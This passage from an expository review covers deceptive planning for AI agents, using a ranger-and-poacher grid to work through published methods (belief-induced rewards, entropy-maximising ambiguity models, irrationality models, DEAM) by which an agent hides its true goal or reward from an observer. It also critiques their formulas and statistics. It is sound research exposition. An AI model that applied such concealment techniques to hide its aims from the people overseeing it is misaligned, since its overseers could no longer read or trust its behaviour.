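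The poacher's posterior depends heavily on how close to optimal he expects her to be. Ramírez and Geffner multiply the cost difference by a constant, β. According to Masters and Sardina, a value above 1 penalises even slight deviations from the best route, while a value below 1 suits an observer who doubts the agent's rationality. If β multiplies the Q-differences in the same way, one step left gives A a posterior of 0.998 when β is 3 and 0.73 when β is 0.5. Liu and colleagues' formula has no such constant, so changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect as changing β. If each move cost 10 instead of 1, the same step would give B a Q-difference of −20, and the poacher would be practically certain of A. If each move cost 0.1, his posterior for A would be only 0.55.

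Savas and colleagues include a parameter for how much efficiency the observer expects. If he expects none, he treats every goal as equally likely wherever the agent goes. Deception is then impossible, and in their experiments the agent takes a shortest route.

The assumption about the list is also stronger than it looks. The candidates' posteriors must add up to 1, so the formula can't assign any probability to the ranger heading for neither waterhole. If the ranger turned round and walked ten cells south to go home, the poacher would still give each waterhole a probability of one half.

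Besides seeing the ranger's movements, the poacher must know the map and the penalty she incurs for each move, or he could not compute the Q-values. Ramírez and Geffner's method works even when some actions go unobserved, but it assumes that the agent and the observer both know the initial state completely and that actions have deterministic effects.

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina explicitly assume that the observer does not expect deception. They consider this reasonable when the observer meets the agent only once or for the first time, but they expect an observer who sees the agent repeatedly to adapt. Liu and colleagues note that a plan that is optimal against one model of the observer is optimal in practice only if the real observer matches that model, and they think this is unlikely.

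### The agent's problem

The ranger's ordinary reward does not depend on what the poacher thinks, so a ranger who maximises it has no reason to prefer going up to going left. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, give the agent such a reason by defining a belief-induced reward, L(s, B, a, t). An ordinary reward may depend on the agent's state s, its action a and the time t, but L also depends on the observer's belief B. In a simple version, L is the ordinary reward plus a term H(B) that depends only on the belief.

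Suppose the poacher lays more snares at A the surer he is that the rhinos are there, and after each move the ranger loses an amount equal to his posterior for A. Without these losses, she would earn 5 by going up three times and then left twice. With them, she loses 3.4 and keeps 1.6. If she goes left first, she loses 4.8 and keeps only 0.2. On a third route, she goes right once, up three times and then left three times. This misleads the poacher for a while, but it takes seven moves, and she again ends with 0.2. If the snares do five times as much damage, her totals for the three routes, in order, are −11.8, −19.0 and −11.2, so the detour to the right is the best.

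Ornik and Topcu find the best policy by treating the observer's belief as part of the state. The ranger's state is then her cell and the poacher's current belief, and each action changes both. If the new belief depends only on the old belief, the agent's state and its action, the problem is another Markov decision process, and standard methods solve it. Ornik and Topcu say an agent deceives when it uses what it knows about the observer's beliefs, or about their effect on its reward, to improve its policy.

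In a test of the idea, robbers know which of three banks holds the money, but the police do not. The police suspect one bank at a time. At each step they have a 10 per cent chance of revising their suspicion, choosing at random among the banks the robbers have just approached. While the robbers are at the right bank, they gain 10 per step if the police suspect another bank and lose 10 if the police suspect that one. Robbers who go straight there and stay end up losing 10 per step, the worst possible result. The optimal policy is to stay until the police suspect the right bank, walk towards another until they suspect that one instead, and then return. This earned about 3.9 per step over 2,000 steps.

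The police in this test are easy to fool because, as Ornik and Topcu point out, they have no memory, so the same trick works every time. The robbers also know exactly what the police suspect and how they revise their suspicions. Ornik and Topcu therefore consider agents who are unsure what the observer believes, how those beliefs change, or how they affect the agents' reward. Robbers who knew only that the chance of the police revising their suspicions was between 5 and 20 per cent still earned about 3.5 per step, as did robbers who knew only that the prize was between 1 and 20. Robbers who did not know whom the police suspected earned less, but still did much better than robbers who went straight to the bank.

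Ornik and Topcu leave open what the observer's belief is about. In another of their examples, the observer knows the agent's goal, and the agent uses camouflage to hide its location. Liu and colleagues narrow the definition to reward functions. Their deceptive reinforcement learning problem is a tuple (S, A, T, r, 𝓡, γ, L), which adds two items to an ordinary decision process: a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards, which includes the real reward r, and a belief-induced reward L. The task is to find a policy that earns high expected reward while making it hard for an observer to tell which reward in 𝓡 is real.

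This definition leaves the choice of L open. Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of reward and deception, but note that the two differ in magnitude. In their experiments, reaching the destination earned a reward of 10,000, while the entropy of three candidates cannot exceed 1.58 bits.

In the grid, let d be the poacher's entropy after each move, and set ω to 0.6. Each time the ranger steps down or back up, she gains 0.6 × 1 for keeping him at 1 bit and loses 0.4 × 1 for the move. This leaves her 0.2 ahead, so she does best to pace up and down for ever and never visit her rhinos. If the penalty for each move is 10 instead of 1, she loses 3.4 per move, and the same ω no longer keeps her pacing. The designer therefore can't choose ω sensibly without also fixing the units of reward. Putting both terms on the same scale may not be enough, according to Liu and colleagues, because a dissimulating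 agent may differ only subtly from an honest one, and d has to reflect that difference.

Another approach is to keep the two quantities separate. Lewis and Miller treat the reward and a deceptiveness score as two objectives, so a designer can set a minimum reward and maximise deceptiveness without deciding how many units of reward one bit is worth. Savas and colleagues require their agent to reach its true goal with the highest possible probability, and within that limit they minimise a cost that is lower in states where the observer is more deceived. The agent might linger in states that have no cost, so they run a second optimisation to pick the quickest of the equally deceptive policies. Liu and colleagues also avoid solving the weighted sum directly, and have their agents choose each action by a simpler rule.

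### Entropy and simulation value

These methods all need a way to score the observer's belief. For dissimulation, the usual score is Shannon entropy, which Masters and Sardina adopted for paths. Their printed formula omits the minus sign, which Lewis and Miller restore. By this measure, the ranger's best first move is a step up, tied with the wasteful step down.

The poacher's entropy is 0.53 bits whether the ranger steps left or right, but the poacher gives the true waterhole a probability of 0.88 after a step left and 0.12 after a step right. Entropy measures only how sure the poacher is, so it cannot distinguish a step that reveals the ranger's secret from one that misleads the poacher about it. The measure of ambiguity that Savas and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it adds up the gaps between the candidates' probabilities, and these are the same size whichever waterhole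 is more probable.

Entropy can even rise as the observer's belief becomes more accurate. The poacher who began with a probability of 0.2 for A was fairly confident of the wrong waterhole. When the ranger stepped left, towards the rhinos, she corrected his mistake, and his entropy rose from 0.72 to 0.94 bits. An agent that maximised entropy would count this as an improvement.

The simulation value does take account of which candidate is true. Masters and Sardina define it at a given step as the probability of the most likely false candidate minus the probability of the true one:

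simulation = max P(false candidate | o) − P(true candidate | o)

It is −0.76 after a step left, 0 after a step up and 0.76 after a step right. Liu and colleagues average it over all the steps observed so far and use this average as their measure of true deceptiveness.

An agent that keeps all the candidates exactly equal has a simulation value of 0, so an agent that only dissimulates cannot be expected to score higher. But an agent can also average 0 by misleading the observer for half the walk and revealing its aim for the other half. The average simulation value is therefore easier to interpret alongside the entropy.

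### The last deceptive point

A user of these measures may also want to know how long the deception lasts. Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the observer gives the true goal a higher probability than any other, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point of a path is the location of its final deceptive step. After it, the true goal always has the highest probability. On the ranger's route up and then left, this point is (0, 3).

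Two further measures apply to whole paths. Deceptive density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps. The ranger's last two steps are truthful, so the density of her route is one half. Deceptive extent is how much of the journey the agent has completed at the last deceptive point. Masters and Sardina calculate it by subtracting the shortest distance still to go from the shortest distance between start and goal, which here gives 5 − 2 = 3. Liu and colleagues describe extent as the distance still to go, which here is 2, so a smaller number is better in their version.

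Extent ignores the number of steps taken. Masters and Sardina explain why with two paths to the same goal. One stops being deceptive at step 312, with 200 steps left, and the other at step 203, with only 10 left. They distinguish deceiving longer, which an agent can do by walking in circles, from deceiving further, which means getting closer to the goal before the observer works it out.

Here are four of the ranger's routes, with the entropy and simulation value averaged over all her moves.

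| Route | Moves | Mean entropy | Mean simulation value | Truthful steps | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 3, left 2 | 5 | 0.73 | −0.35 | 2 | 3 |
| Left 2, up 3 | 5 | 0.21 | −0.92 | 5 | 0 |
| Right 1, up 3, left 3 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 2 | 3 |
| Down 1, up 4, left 2 | 7 | 0.81 | −0.25 | 2 | 3 |

The route that begins with a pointless step down has the highest mean entropy. It also has a better simulation value than the route that goes straight up, although the poacher learns where she is going at the same place on both. The two extra moves improve both averages because she makes them while his belief is still at one half. Extent and density are the same for both routes, which seems more sensible.

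The layout of the grid limits how far the deception can go. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to a false goal, and c the distance between the two goals. Somewhere on a shortest route from one goal to the other, the observer's probabilities for the two are equal. If that place is x from the true goal, it is c − x from the false one. The observer judges each goal by how much closer the agent has come to it since the start, so the probabilities are equal when

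x − a = (c − x) − b, which gives x = (c + a − b) / 2.

With several false goals, Masters and Sardina take the smallest value of x. Once the agent is closer to the true goal than this, the observer will give that goal the highest probability. For the ranger, x = (4 + 5 − 5) / 2 = 2, so no route can hide A beyond (0, 3), and the route straight up is already as good as any. If B were at (−4, 3), directly behind A, x would be 0. She could then walk all the way to her rhinos while the poacher still gave A a probability of one half, and he would learn the true goal only when she stopped there.

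These formulas depend on distances, which many planning problems do not have. In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues later proposed methods and measures of deception for planning problems in general.

Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of path on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three false goals in random places. The shortest paths had an average length of 216. Paths that went to a false goal first and then turned towards the true one averaged 375. The shortest fully deceptive paths averaged 249, about 15 per cent longer than the shortest paths overall. To find them, the program excluded every location where the true goal looked most likely, up to the last point where the layout allows deception, then found the shortest route through the remaining locations. Many of the ordinary shortest paths were also deceptive at first. A tenth of the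 way to that last point, 78 per cent of them had not yet revealed the true goal, but just before it this had fallen to 12 per cent.

The 15 per cent is what it takes to fool one particular observer, because the program planned its paths with the same kind of formula that was later used to judge them. A person might not be fooled for as long, as Masters and Sardina recognise for paths that visit a false goal first. If the ranger walks to B and carries on without stopping, anyone watching can rule B out at once. But the naive observer's formula still gives B a probability of 0.88 on her next step, and B remains the most probable goal until she is halfway to A.

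## Ambiguous and irrational actions

Masters and Sardina's program for finding fully deceptive paths needs a map and plans the whole route before the agent sets out. Liu and colleagues proposed two methods meant to work for any reward function, including those unrelated to distance. In their ambiguity model, the agent takes whichever useful action leaves the observer most uncertain. In their irrationality model, it mixes in actions that make little sense under any of the candidate rewards. In both models, the agent chooses one action at a time, using Q-functions it has learned in advance.

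### The ambiguity model

The agent first learns a separate Q-function for every candidate reward. The ranger on the grid would train twice, once as if the 10 points were at waterhole A, where her rhinos are, and once as if they were at B, which is empty. For their path-planning experiments, Liu and colleagues used value iteration, which starts with arbitrary Q-values, replaces each one with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and repeats this until the values stop changing. Value iteration requires the program to know where every action leads, and Lewis and Miller later found that the ambiguity model performs badly without that knowledge.

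Once it has the Q-functions, the agent goes through the same routine before every action. For each action open to it, it calculates what the naive observer's posterior would be afterwards. It discards the actions that make no progress on the real reward. Among the rest, it takes the one that would leave the posterior with the highest entropy. Lewis and Miller write this as

π(o, s) = argmax over a in A⁺ of −Σᵢ P(rᵢ | o, a) log₂ P(rᵢ | o, a)

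where o is everything the observer has seen so far and A⁺ is the set of actions that pass the progress test. Liu and colleagues print "arg min" in front of the same expression, although their text says that the agent maximises entropy. Taken literally, their version would make the agent as revealing as possible, and the ranger's first step would be left, straight towards A's side of the map.

The progress test matters as much as the entropy. Suppose the ranger has gone up three times and stands at (0, 3), and the poacher's uncertainty is still 1 bit. Turning left would reduce that uncertainty to 0.53 bits, while stepping up again or back down would keep it at 1 bit, so an agent that considered only entropy would never turn left.

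Lewis and Miller print the test as follows, and Liu and colleagues give nearly the same one. An action a in state s passes if

Q(s, a) − R > δ, where R = Q(s′, a′) − Q(s₀, a₀).

All the Q-values here are for the real reward. The pair (s′, a′) is the agent's previous state and action, (s₀, a₀) is its first, and δ is a threshold, which both papers set to 0 in their experiments. The test's stated aim is to discard actions that do not move the agent towards its reward, but on the grid it discards nothing. Before her first move the ranger has no previous action, so R is 0, and a step down has a Q-value of 3 and passes. By the time she reaches (0, 3), R is 7 − 5 = 2. The step left then has a Q-value of 8 and the other three steps have 6, so all four pass again, and she can keep moving up and down indefinitely within two cells of her rhinos.

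The test doesn't work because a Q-value includes all the reward still to come, while R contains only the change since the start. A large enough prize therefore makes every action look like progress. A step down takes the ranger away from her rhinos, yet it passes the test when the prize is 10. If the prize were 6, the step's Q-value would be −1 and it would fail. The prize in Liu and colleagues' experiments was 10,000. Their agents still reached their destinations, so the program presumably applied a stricter test than the published one.

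A test that matches both papers' descriptions would compare the most reward the agent can expect before and after the step. At the start, the ranger can expect at most 5. After a step up or left she is four moves from the rhinos and can expect 6, while after a step right or down she can expect only 4. Up and left therefore both count as progress, and she goes up because that leaves more entropy in the poacher's beliefs. She goes up twice more for the same reason. At (0, 3) only the step left brings her closer, so she takes it. The ambiguity model then produces the route up three and left two, which hides her aim as far as the layout allows.

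Liu and colleagues say that neither of their models explicitly models the observer. That is hard to accept for this one, because it maximises the entropy of the naive observer's posterior. Lewis and Miller defend the claim better, arguing that an action which moves equally towards two rewards makes them indistinguishable, whatever method the observer uses. This is true if the observer expects the action equally often under either reward. It did not hold for the poacher who had noticed that rangers climb the ridge mainly when their animals are in the east.

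Except when there are ties, the rule also sends the ranger along the same route each time. This is harmless on a single journey, but *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* shows that an observer who learns over 400 journeys comes to exploit the largely fixed path.

### Zigzags and pruning

With more than two candidate reward functions, an agent that tries to keep all of them probable tends to zigzag. Suppose the ranger's rhinos are at (6, 6) and there are empty waterholes at (0, 10) and (10, 0). Each move reduces her reward by only 0.1, so the poacher can infer little from any one move. A step up takes her towards the rhinos and (0, 10) but away from (10, 0), while a step right takes her towards the rhinos and (10, 0) but away from (0, 10). Both are equally good first moves, and she happens to go up. A second step up would leave the poacher with 1.56 bits of uncertainty.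 A step right would leave him with 1.58, because it restores some of the probability that (10, 0) lost. So she goes right, then up, then right again, following a staircase path to the rhinos.

This staircase doesn't lengthen her route, since every step lies on a shortest route. Liu and colleagues' agents can also move diagonally, with each diagonal step having length √2, and for them a zigzag can be much longer than the direct route. If the destination is ten cells due north, the straight route has length 10. An agent that alternates between northwest and northeast gets closer with every step, so a progress test will not stop it, but its route has length 14.1.

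The remedy is to exclude a false candidate from an action's entropy calculation if that action would move the agent away from it. In the ranger's case, a step up excludes (10, 0) and a step right excludes (0, 10). After her first step up, a second one leaves the rhinos and (0, 10) equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. A step right leaves the rhinos and (10, 0), and the entropy is slightly lower, at 0.99 bits, because (10, 0) has already lost some probability. She therefore keeps going up until she is level with the rhinos and then turns right, which gives her route one corner instead of eleven.

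Liu and colleagues illustrate the same effect on an open map with one real destination and three false ones. Without pruning, the agent zigzags, but with pruning it makes three turns and gives up on one false destination at each. The escort driver in Paris does something similar when he turns right. His turn probably rules out one of the three destinations, but his route still fits the other two.

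The threshold δ controls how readily the agent drops a candidate. At 0, the agent drops any candidate that the action does not advance. A negative value makes it more tolerant, and at minus infinity it keeps every candidate. The agent rechecks all the candidates at each step, so a dropped one can return. The designer can set a minimum number to keep, in case the check would remove every false candidate at once and leave no ambiguity. Lewis and Miller varied the threshold in a later version of the agent, where it governs the progress test. When they relaxed it too far, the agent wandered between the candidates and never reached its real goal.

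### The irrationality model

Some behaviour makes no sense for any goal the agent might have. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, imagine a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes makes sense only if she is making boiled potatoes, but heating the oven is useless for all three dishes. She would also waste effort if she got out a frying pan, peeled some potatoes and opened a can of soup, because some of that work is useless whichever dish she is making.

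Masters and Sardina wanted to help observers recognise irrational behaviour. For each possible goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the agent's actions so far. The highest of these ratios is their measure of the agent's rationality. An agent scores 1 if its actions so far fit a best plan for at least one goal, and it scores lower the more effort it has wasted, whichever goal it has. They suggest that observers could watch an agent more closely if its score is very low.

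Liu and colleagues took the idea over to the agent's side and had it seek out irrational behaviour. They replace the ratio with the Q-differences from the observer's formula and define the irrationality of a sequence of actions as

IM(o) = 1 − maxᵢ Δᵢ(o).

If the actions are optimal for at least one candidate, the largest Δ is 0 and the irrationality is 1. If they waste two moves under every candidate, it is 3. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted score,

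(1 − α) × Q′(s, a) + α × IM(o, a)

where Q′ is the Q-value for the real reward, rescaled so that the worst action in the state gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent is honest, and higher values make it more erratic. The following table applies the formula to the ranger's first move on the original grid.

| First move | Rescaled Q-value | Irrationality | Score at α = 0.3 | Score at α = 0.5 |
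|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Down | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A step up and a step left score the same at every value of α below 1, although a step up gives the poacher no information and a step left raises his posterior for the rhinos' waterhole to 0.88. The rule does not reward ambiguity itself. A step down scores 3α, so it has the highest score when α is greater than 1/3. When α is below 1/3, the ranger behaves exactly like an honest ranger with no preference among the shortest routes.

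When α is above 1/3, the ranger keeps walking south on an open grid and never sees her rhinos. At α = 0.5, after one step south, a second step south scores 2.5 and a step back north scores 2. After two steps south, the scores are 3.5 and 3. Each further step south adds the same amount to her irrationality, so she never turns back. Liu and colleagues observe something like this at α = 0.3 on one of their maps, where the agent spends a long time in a bottom corner. They also say that the agent becomes more rational as it nears its destination, but the printed rule does not produce this on the ranger's grid.

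Masters and Sardina's ratio would work better here. One step down lowers it from 1 to 5/7 and a second lowers it to 5/9, so each additional detour lowers it by less than the one before. If irrationality is measured as 1 minus this ratio and α is 0.8, the ranger steps down once and then heads for her rhinos. She still has no reason to choose up over left on the way.

Whether wasted steps conceal anything depends on the observer. Masters and Sardina compared methods of goal recognition on an agent that sets off directly towards one of three goals and then walks in loops. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with β at 0.1, the probability of that goal rises from 0.42 to 0.48 after two loops. Masters and Sardina prove that whenever behaviour becomes worse by the same amount for every goal, this formula raises the probability of the most likely goal. They consider this a defect. Under their own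 formula, the probability starts at 0.98, falls to 0.43 after two loops, and is close to one third if the looping goes on. For the naive observer in Liu and colleagues' model, wasted moves cancel out of the calculation, so it is as confident after a loop as before.

An irrational agent is therefore well suited to hiding its reward function from an observer who becomes less sure of his conclusions when an agent behaves erratically. Liu and colleagues evaluated their agents with a naive recogniser. They could not use Masters and Sardina's recogniser because the irrationality model builds on the same idea, so the test would have been circular.

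### Path planning and Pacman

Liu and colleagues compared an honest agent, an ambiguity agent with δ set to 0, and two irrationality agents with α set to 0.3 and 0.5. The first set of tests used five kinds of map: an empty grid of 49 by 49 cells, one with a few large obstacles, one with many small ones, a grid of 100 by 100 cells with large islands, and another with rooms and corridors. They made eight versions of each by varying the position of the destinations and their number (three or five). The second set used ten maps from a teaching version of the game Pacman, in which the agents learned approximate Q-functions by playing. A recogniser estimated the probability of the real reward after each tenth of the path.

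Every agent's real reward became easier to identify as the agent progressed. In path planning this is inevitable, because the real goal always looks most probable once the agent is close enough to it. On average, though, the recogniser gave the real reward a lower probability for the deceptive agents than for the honest one. The next table gives the simulation values, averaged along the path.

| Agent | Mean simulation value | Standard deviation | Comparison with the honest agent |
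|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 | 0.17 | |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 | 0.18 | t(98) = 2.05, p = .04 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.3 | −0.13 | 0.24 | t(98) = 2.64, p = .009 |
| Irrationality, α = 0.5 or 0.6 | −0.009 | 0.21 | t(98) = 6.06, p < .001 |

The last agent has two values of α because the paper is inconsistent. It gives 0.5 in the description of the experiment and the discussion of path costs, but labels the agent "IR_0.6" in the statistical results.

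Every mean is negative, so on average the recogniser still gave the real reward a higher probability than any false one. The ambiguity agent reduced the real reward's lead from 24 percentage points to 16. This effect is modest, and the statistics behind it are weak. Liu and colleagues describe their tests as "paired t-tests for independent samples", which is a contradiction. The 98 degrees of freedom fit a comparison of two independent sets of 50 maps, although the agents travelled the same maps. Liu and colleagues also report no correction for making three comparisons. With a simple correction, which divides the usual threshold of .05 by three, the results for both irrationality agents would still be significant, but the ambiguity agent's would not.

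Lewis and Miller provide stronger evidence for the ambiguity model. They reran it on the same 40 path-planning layouts, paired the results by layout, and compared the average probability of the real goal over the journey. This was 0.65 for the ambiguity agent and 0.74 for the honest one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The average path cost was 69.7 for the ambiguity agent and 60.6 for the honest one, so concealment made the journey about 15 per cent longer. The replication is not fully independent, because Tim Miller is an author of both papers and the observer is again naive.

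The irrationality agents look better in the table, but they took much longer paths. With α at 0.5, some of their paths were over four times as long as the honest one. If the discount factor is 0.99, a reward 60 steps away is worth 55 per cent of its full value, compared with 50 per cent at 69 steps and only 9 per cent at 240. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent that cares about its reward may do better with the ambiguity model or a low α, and in some cases by being honest.

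Part of the irrationality agents' advantage may also come from the scoring. The ranger's pointless step down improved her average, and a longer detour improves it more. If she walks ten cells south and back before taking her usual route, her mean simulation value rises from −0.35 to −0.07, although the poacher works out where she is going at the same cell as before. The checkpoints have a similar weakness. If a path is four times as long, its first tenth contains four times as many steps, but an agent that has spent them wandering may be no closer to its destination than when it began. For this reason, Lewis and Miller warn that probabilities at a given percentage of the path need to be read alongside the path cost.

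The score is an odd choice for these agents. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses the same gap between probabilities to define exaggeration, in which an agent heads for a decoy before turning to its real goal, and it defines ambiguity with a separate formula. Liu and colleagues designed the ambiguity agent to maximise the observer's entropy, but they do not report entropy.

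Liu and colleagues cite two sources for their recogniser. One is a method by Mor Vered and colleagues that divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan through the observed actions. Masters and Sardina show that when an agent wastes enough moves, this method wrongly begins to give more probability to whichever goal is furthest from the start. If the experiments relied on that formula, it would have caused some of the recogniser's mistakes about the irrationality agents, and a better observer would not make them.

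Liu and colleagues attribute the long paths of the irrationality agents to randomness. The rule they print has no random element, so their program may have broken ties at random or included something the paper leaves out. The ambiguity agent's paths were slightly longer on maps with five destinations than on maps with three, because the additional false goals divert it. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent with many false goals might use only some of them to calculate entropy.

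Deception was easier in Pacman than in path planning. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a path-planning agent has a single reward, at its destination, and rules out the false destinations one after another as it approaches. If so, deception would be easier for agents with more varied rewards, but ten maps of one game are weak evidence.

### What people guessed

Liu and colleagues also tested their agents on people. They cut off each of the four agents' paths on the 40 path-planning maps at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length, which gave 480 pictures. They recruited 69 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw 38 of the pictures, chosen at random, and estimated how likely each destination was. Unlike the naive recogniser, the participants were told that the agent might try to hide its destination.

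After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. It improved as they saw more of the path, but overall they were less accurate than the recogniser, even about the honest agent. The deceptive agents fooled them more on maps with five destinations than with three.

The ambiguity agent's results on three-destination maps are not encouraging. At 75 per cent of the path, participants identified its destination more often than the honest agent's, though by less than 3 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. At 25 per cent, participants could hardly tell where any agent was going, so any advantage the ambiguity model had must have come around the middle of the path. Liu and colleagues plot average accuracies and report no statistical tests for this part of the study.

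The participants' suspicion also affected their view of the honest agent. Early in its journey, they gave some false destination a higher probability, on average, than the real one. The recogniser never made this mistake with the honest agent. Liu and colleagues think the participants expected a trick and assumed the agent wasn't heading where it seemed to be. If so, a warning about dissimulation led them to look for simulation, which helped conceal the goal of an agent that was walking straight to it.

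This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because every participant received the warning, leaving no unsuspecting group for comparison. The participants may simply have been poor at judging distances around obstacles, or they may have been in a hurry. They earned four dollars for the session and took 11.5 minutes on average, or about 18 seconds per picture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little incentive to be right. Careless guessing pushes the accuracy for every agent towards chance, which makes the honest agent look deceptive and hides real differences between the agents.

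Participants who watched the deceptive agents still rated a false destination as more probable than the real one at 75 per cent of the path, although the recogniser had identified the real destination by then. Liu and colleagues suggest that people are slower than an algorithm to draw the right conclusion, and they note that an algorithm that accounted for deception might give different results.

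Other experiments suggest that people do not judge routes as the naive observer does. Savas and colleagues showed users parts of routes on a 9-by-9 grid with two possible goals. Users guessed wrong until half-way along routes that first headed for a decoy, whereas the route from another deceptive method revealed its goal a quarter of the way along. The two studies are hard to compare directly because these users had fewer goals to choose from than Liu and colleagues' participants, and the successful routes deceived users by simulation.

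A finding by Berkovitz is a bigger problem for the irrationality model. In experiments that *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* re-examines, people often recognised the goal of a movement quickly and correctly when the movement was far from optimal, and took longer with optimal movements. The naive observer's formula cannot account for this, because it treats efficient progress towards a goal as the only sign that an agent wants it. Berkovitz's movements were not attempts at concealment, and a deliberately inefficient route may be harder to read. Still, a long, unusual path gives a person more to look at, and some of it may reveal the destination.

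## Concealment in unknown and uncertain environments

The ambiguity model used value iteration, which requires knowing where every action leads. A ranger in an unfamiliar forest must instead learn by trying routes, an approach called model-free learning. The ambiguity model's rule needs only Q-functions, so in principle it should also work with learned ones. But it performed poorly, which Lewis and Miller traced to where the agent explores during training.

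### Misdirected exploration

Each of the model's Q-functions comes from a separate learner that practises collecting only its own reward. Suppose the ranger's learner for waterhole A settles on going left twice and then up three times, while the learner for B goes right twice and then up. Each gets good estimates for the cells on its own route, but neither often visits the column between them, where the concealing route runs. When the ranger later reaches (0, 3), she needs to know that a step left is worth 8 and any other step 6, but her estimates for that cell rest on very few visits and may rank the steps in any order.

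If the Q-values are wrong, the progress test may keep steps that lead away from the goal, and the entropy calculation may rate a revealing step as ambiguous. In Lewis and Miller's examples, the agent sometimes moved away from its goal without approaching a false one, or walked in circles near the start. On some maps it strayed into unfamiliar cells and never reached its goal. Value iteration avoids the problem because it updates every state, including those that no honest route passes through.

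### Training on the concealing route

Lewis and Miller's remedy is the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM). It trains all the learners together and lets the concealing policy choose the actions during training, so the agent trains in the parts of the environment it will later visit.

1. The learner for each candidate reward proposes one action.
2. The program discards proposals that fail the progress test.
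3. For each remaining action, it calculates the entropy of the naive observer's posterior.
4. It picks an action at random, favouring those with higher entropy.
5. It stores the outcome in every learner's memory, along with the reward that learner's candidate would have given.

Because the memory is shared, a walk towards A also improves the estimates for B. This requires an off-policy learning method, which can learn about one policy from actions that policy would not have selected.

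A temperature, τ, controls the randomness in the fourth step. If eᵢ is the entropy after action aᵢ, then

P(aᵢ) = exp(eᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/τ).

The temperature starts at 1 and falls by 10 per cent after each training episode. Suppose the proposals for the ranger's first move are up and left. Going up leaves the poacher with 1 bit of uncertainty, while going left leaves him with 0.53 bits. At first she goes up 62 per cent of the time. After 22 episodes the temperature is just below 0.1, and she goes up 99 per cent of the time.

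The early randomness prevents one learner from controlling which steps the agent takes. Suppose B's learner starts with much larger Q-values than A's. A step proposed by A's learner then looks very wasteful for B, so the posterior shifts toward A and the entropy drops. A step proposed by B's learner wastes little under A's small values, so the entropy stays high. An agent that always chose the step with the highest entropy would keep following B's proposals and collecting B's reward, which would raise B's values further. When Lewis and Miller started the temperature low or reduced it very quickly, the agent became unstable and its paths became long.

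DEAM also handles continuous actions, such as a robot's choice of any direction and speed. The ambiguity model compares every available action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. DEAM therefore uses actor-critic learners, each with an actor that proposes an action and a critic that estimates its Q-value. DEAM compares only the actors' proposals, and it calculates Q-differences against each actor's own choice instead of the best possible action.

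The drawback is that the actors may not propose the most ambiguous action. On open ground, A's actor would head straight for A and B's straight for B. Neither is likely to propose due north, the one direction that favours neither waterhole, so the ranger could only approximate it by zigzagging. Lewis and Miller acknowledge the general problem, but on maps with discrete moves they found no significant loss compared with the value-iteration version.

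### Results with a passive observer

DEAM was tested on Liu and colleagues' 40 discrete path-planning layouts and on 32 layouts with continuous movement. The model-free agents trained for 2.4 million steps on layouts with three destinations and 3 million on those with five. The table gives averages for the discrete layouts.

| Agent | Probability of real goal | Path cost | Steps after last deceptive point |
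|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.74 | 60.6 | 29.0 |
| Ambiguity, value iteration | 0.65 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
| Ambiguity, model-free | 0.61 | 124 | 80.0 |
| DEAM | 0.62 | 76.1 | 24.9 |

The model-free ambiguity agent seems to conceal its goal best, but its average includes journeys on which it never reached the goal and so never revealed it. The last column is more informative. It shows that the observer had 80 steps left to act after identifying this agent's goal, compared with 25 for DEAM.

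Lewis and Miller summarise the path costs as 1.1 times the optimal cost for DEAM and 1.6 times for the model-free ambiguity agent. The averages in the table give higher ratios, about 1.26 and 2.05. The lower figures may be medians, which a few very long journeys would hardly affect. DEAM's path costs are clearly lower on either set of figures. They settled after about 70 per cent of the training steps, while those of the model-free ambiguity agent never did. With continuous movement, DEAM lowered the average probability of the real goal from 0.71 to 0.58, but its path costs were 38 per cent higher than the honest agent's.

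### When raising entropy backfires

In a second test, the observer could act. The agent carried something valuable to its goal, and a pirate tried to catch it there. The pirate started from a random place, moved one step at a time like the agent, and always headed for the goal it considered most likely. On the discrete maps it caught DEAM in 54.0 per cent of trials, the value-iteration agent in 57.1, the honest agent in 64.5 and the model-free ambiguity agent in 79.5. DEAM was caught only about one-sixth less often than the honest agent.

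One reason is that the pirate's path depends only on which destination he thinks is most likely, and entropy can rise without changing that. Suppose the poacher gives A a probability of 0.9, and the ranger makes a detour that lowers it to 0.6. The poacher's entropy roughly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, but he still thinks A is the most likely destination. He keeps walking there, and the detour gives him extra time to arrive. According to Lewis and Miller, this often happens near the end of a journey, when the pirate is already confident. In one of their examples, the pirate caught DEAM in a situation where the honest agent escaped.

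Changing an observer's belief may achieve nothing if the false goal lies on the way to the real one. Suppose the poacher is at (6, 3), east of both waterholes, and the ranger is going to A, at (−2, 3). She persuades him that she is going to B, at (2, 3), so he walks west, as he would have done to reach A.

To avoid both mistakes, an agent must consider where the pirate is and where the pirate would go under each belief it might hold. Neither DEAM nor the ambiguity model does this. Ornik and Topcu's belief-induced reward could represent it, if the state included the pirate's position and the reward penalised capture instead of certainty.

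### Planning with known odds

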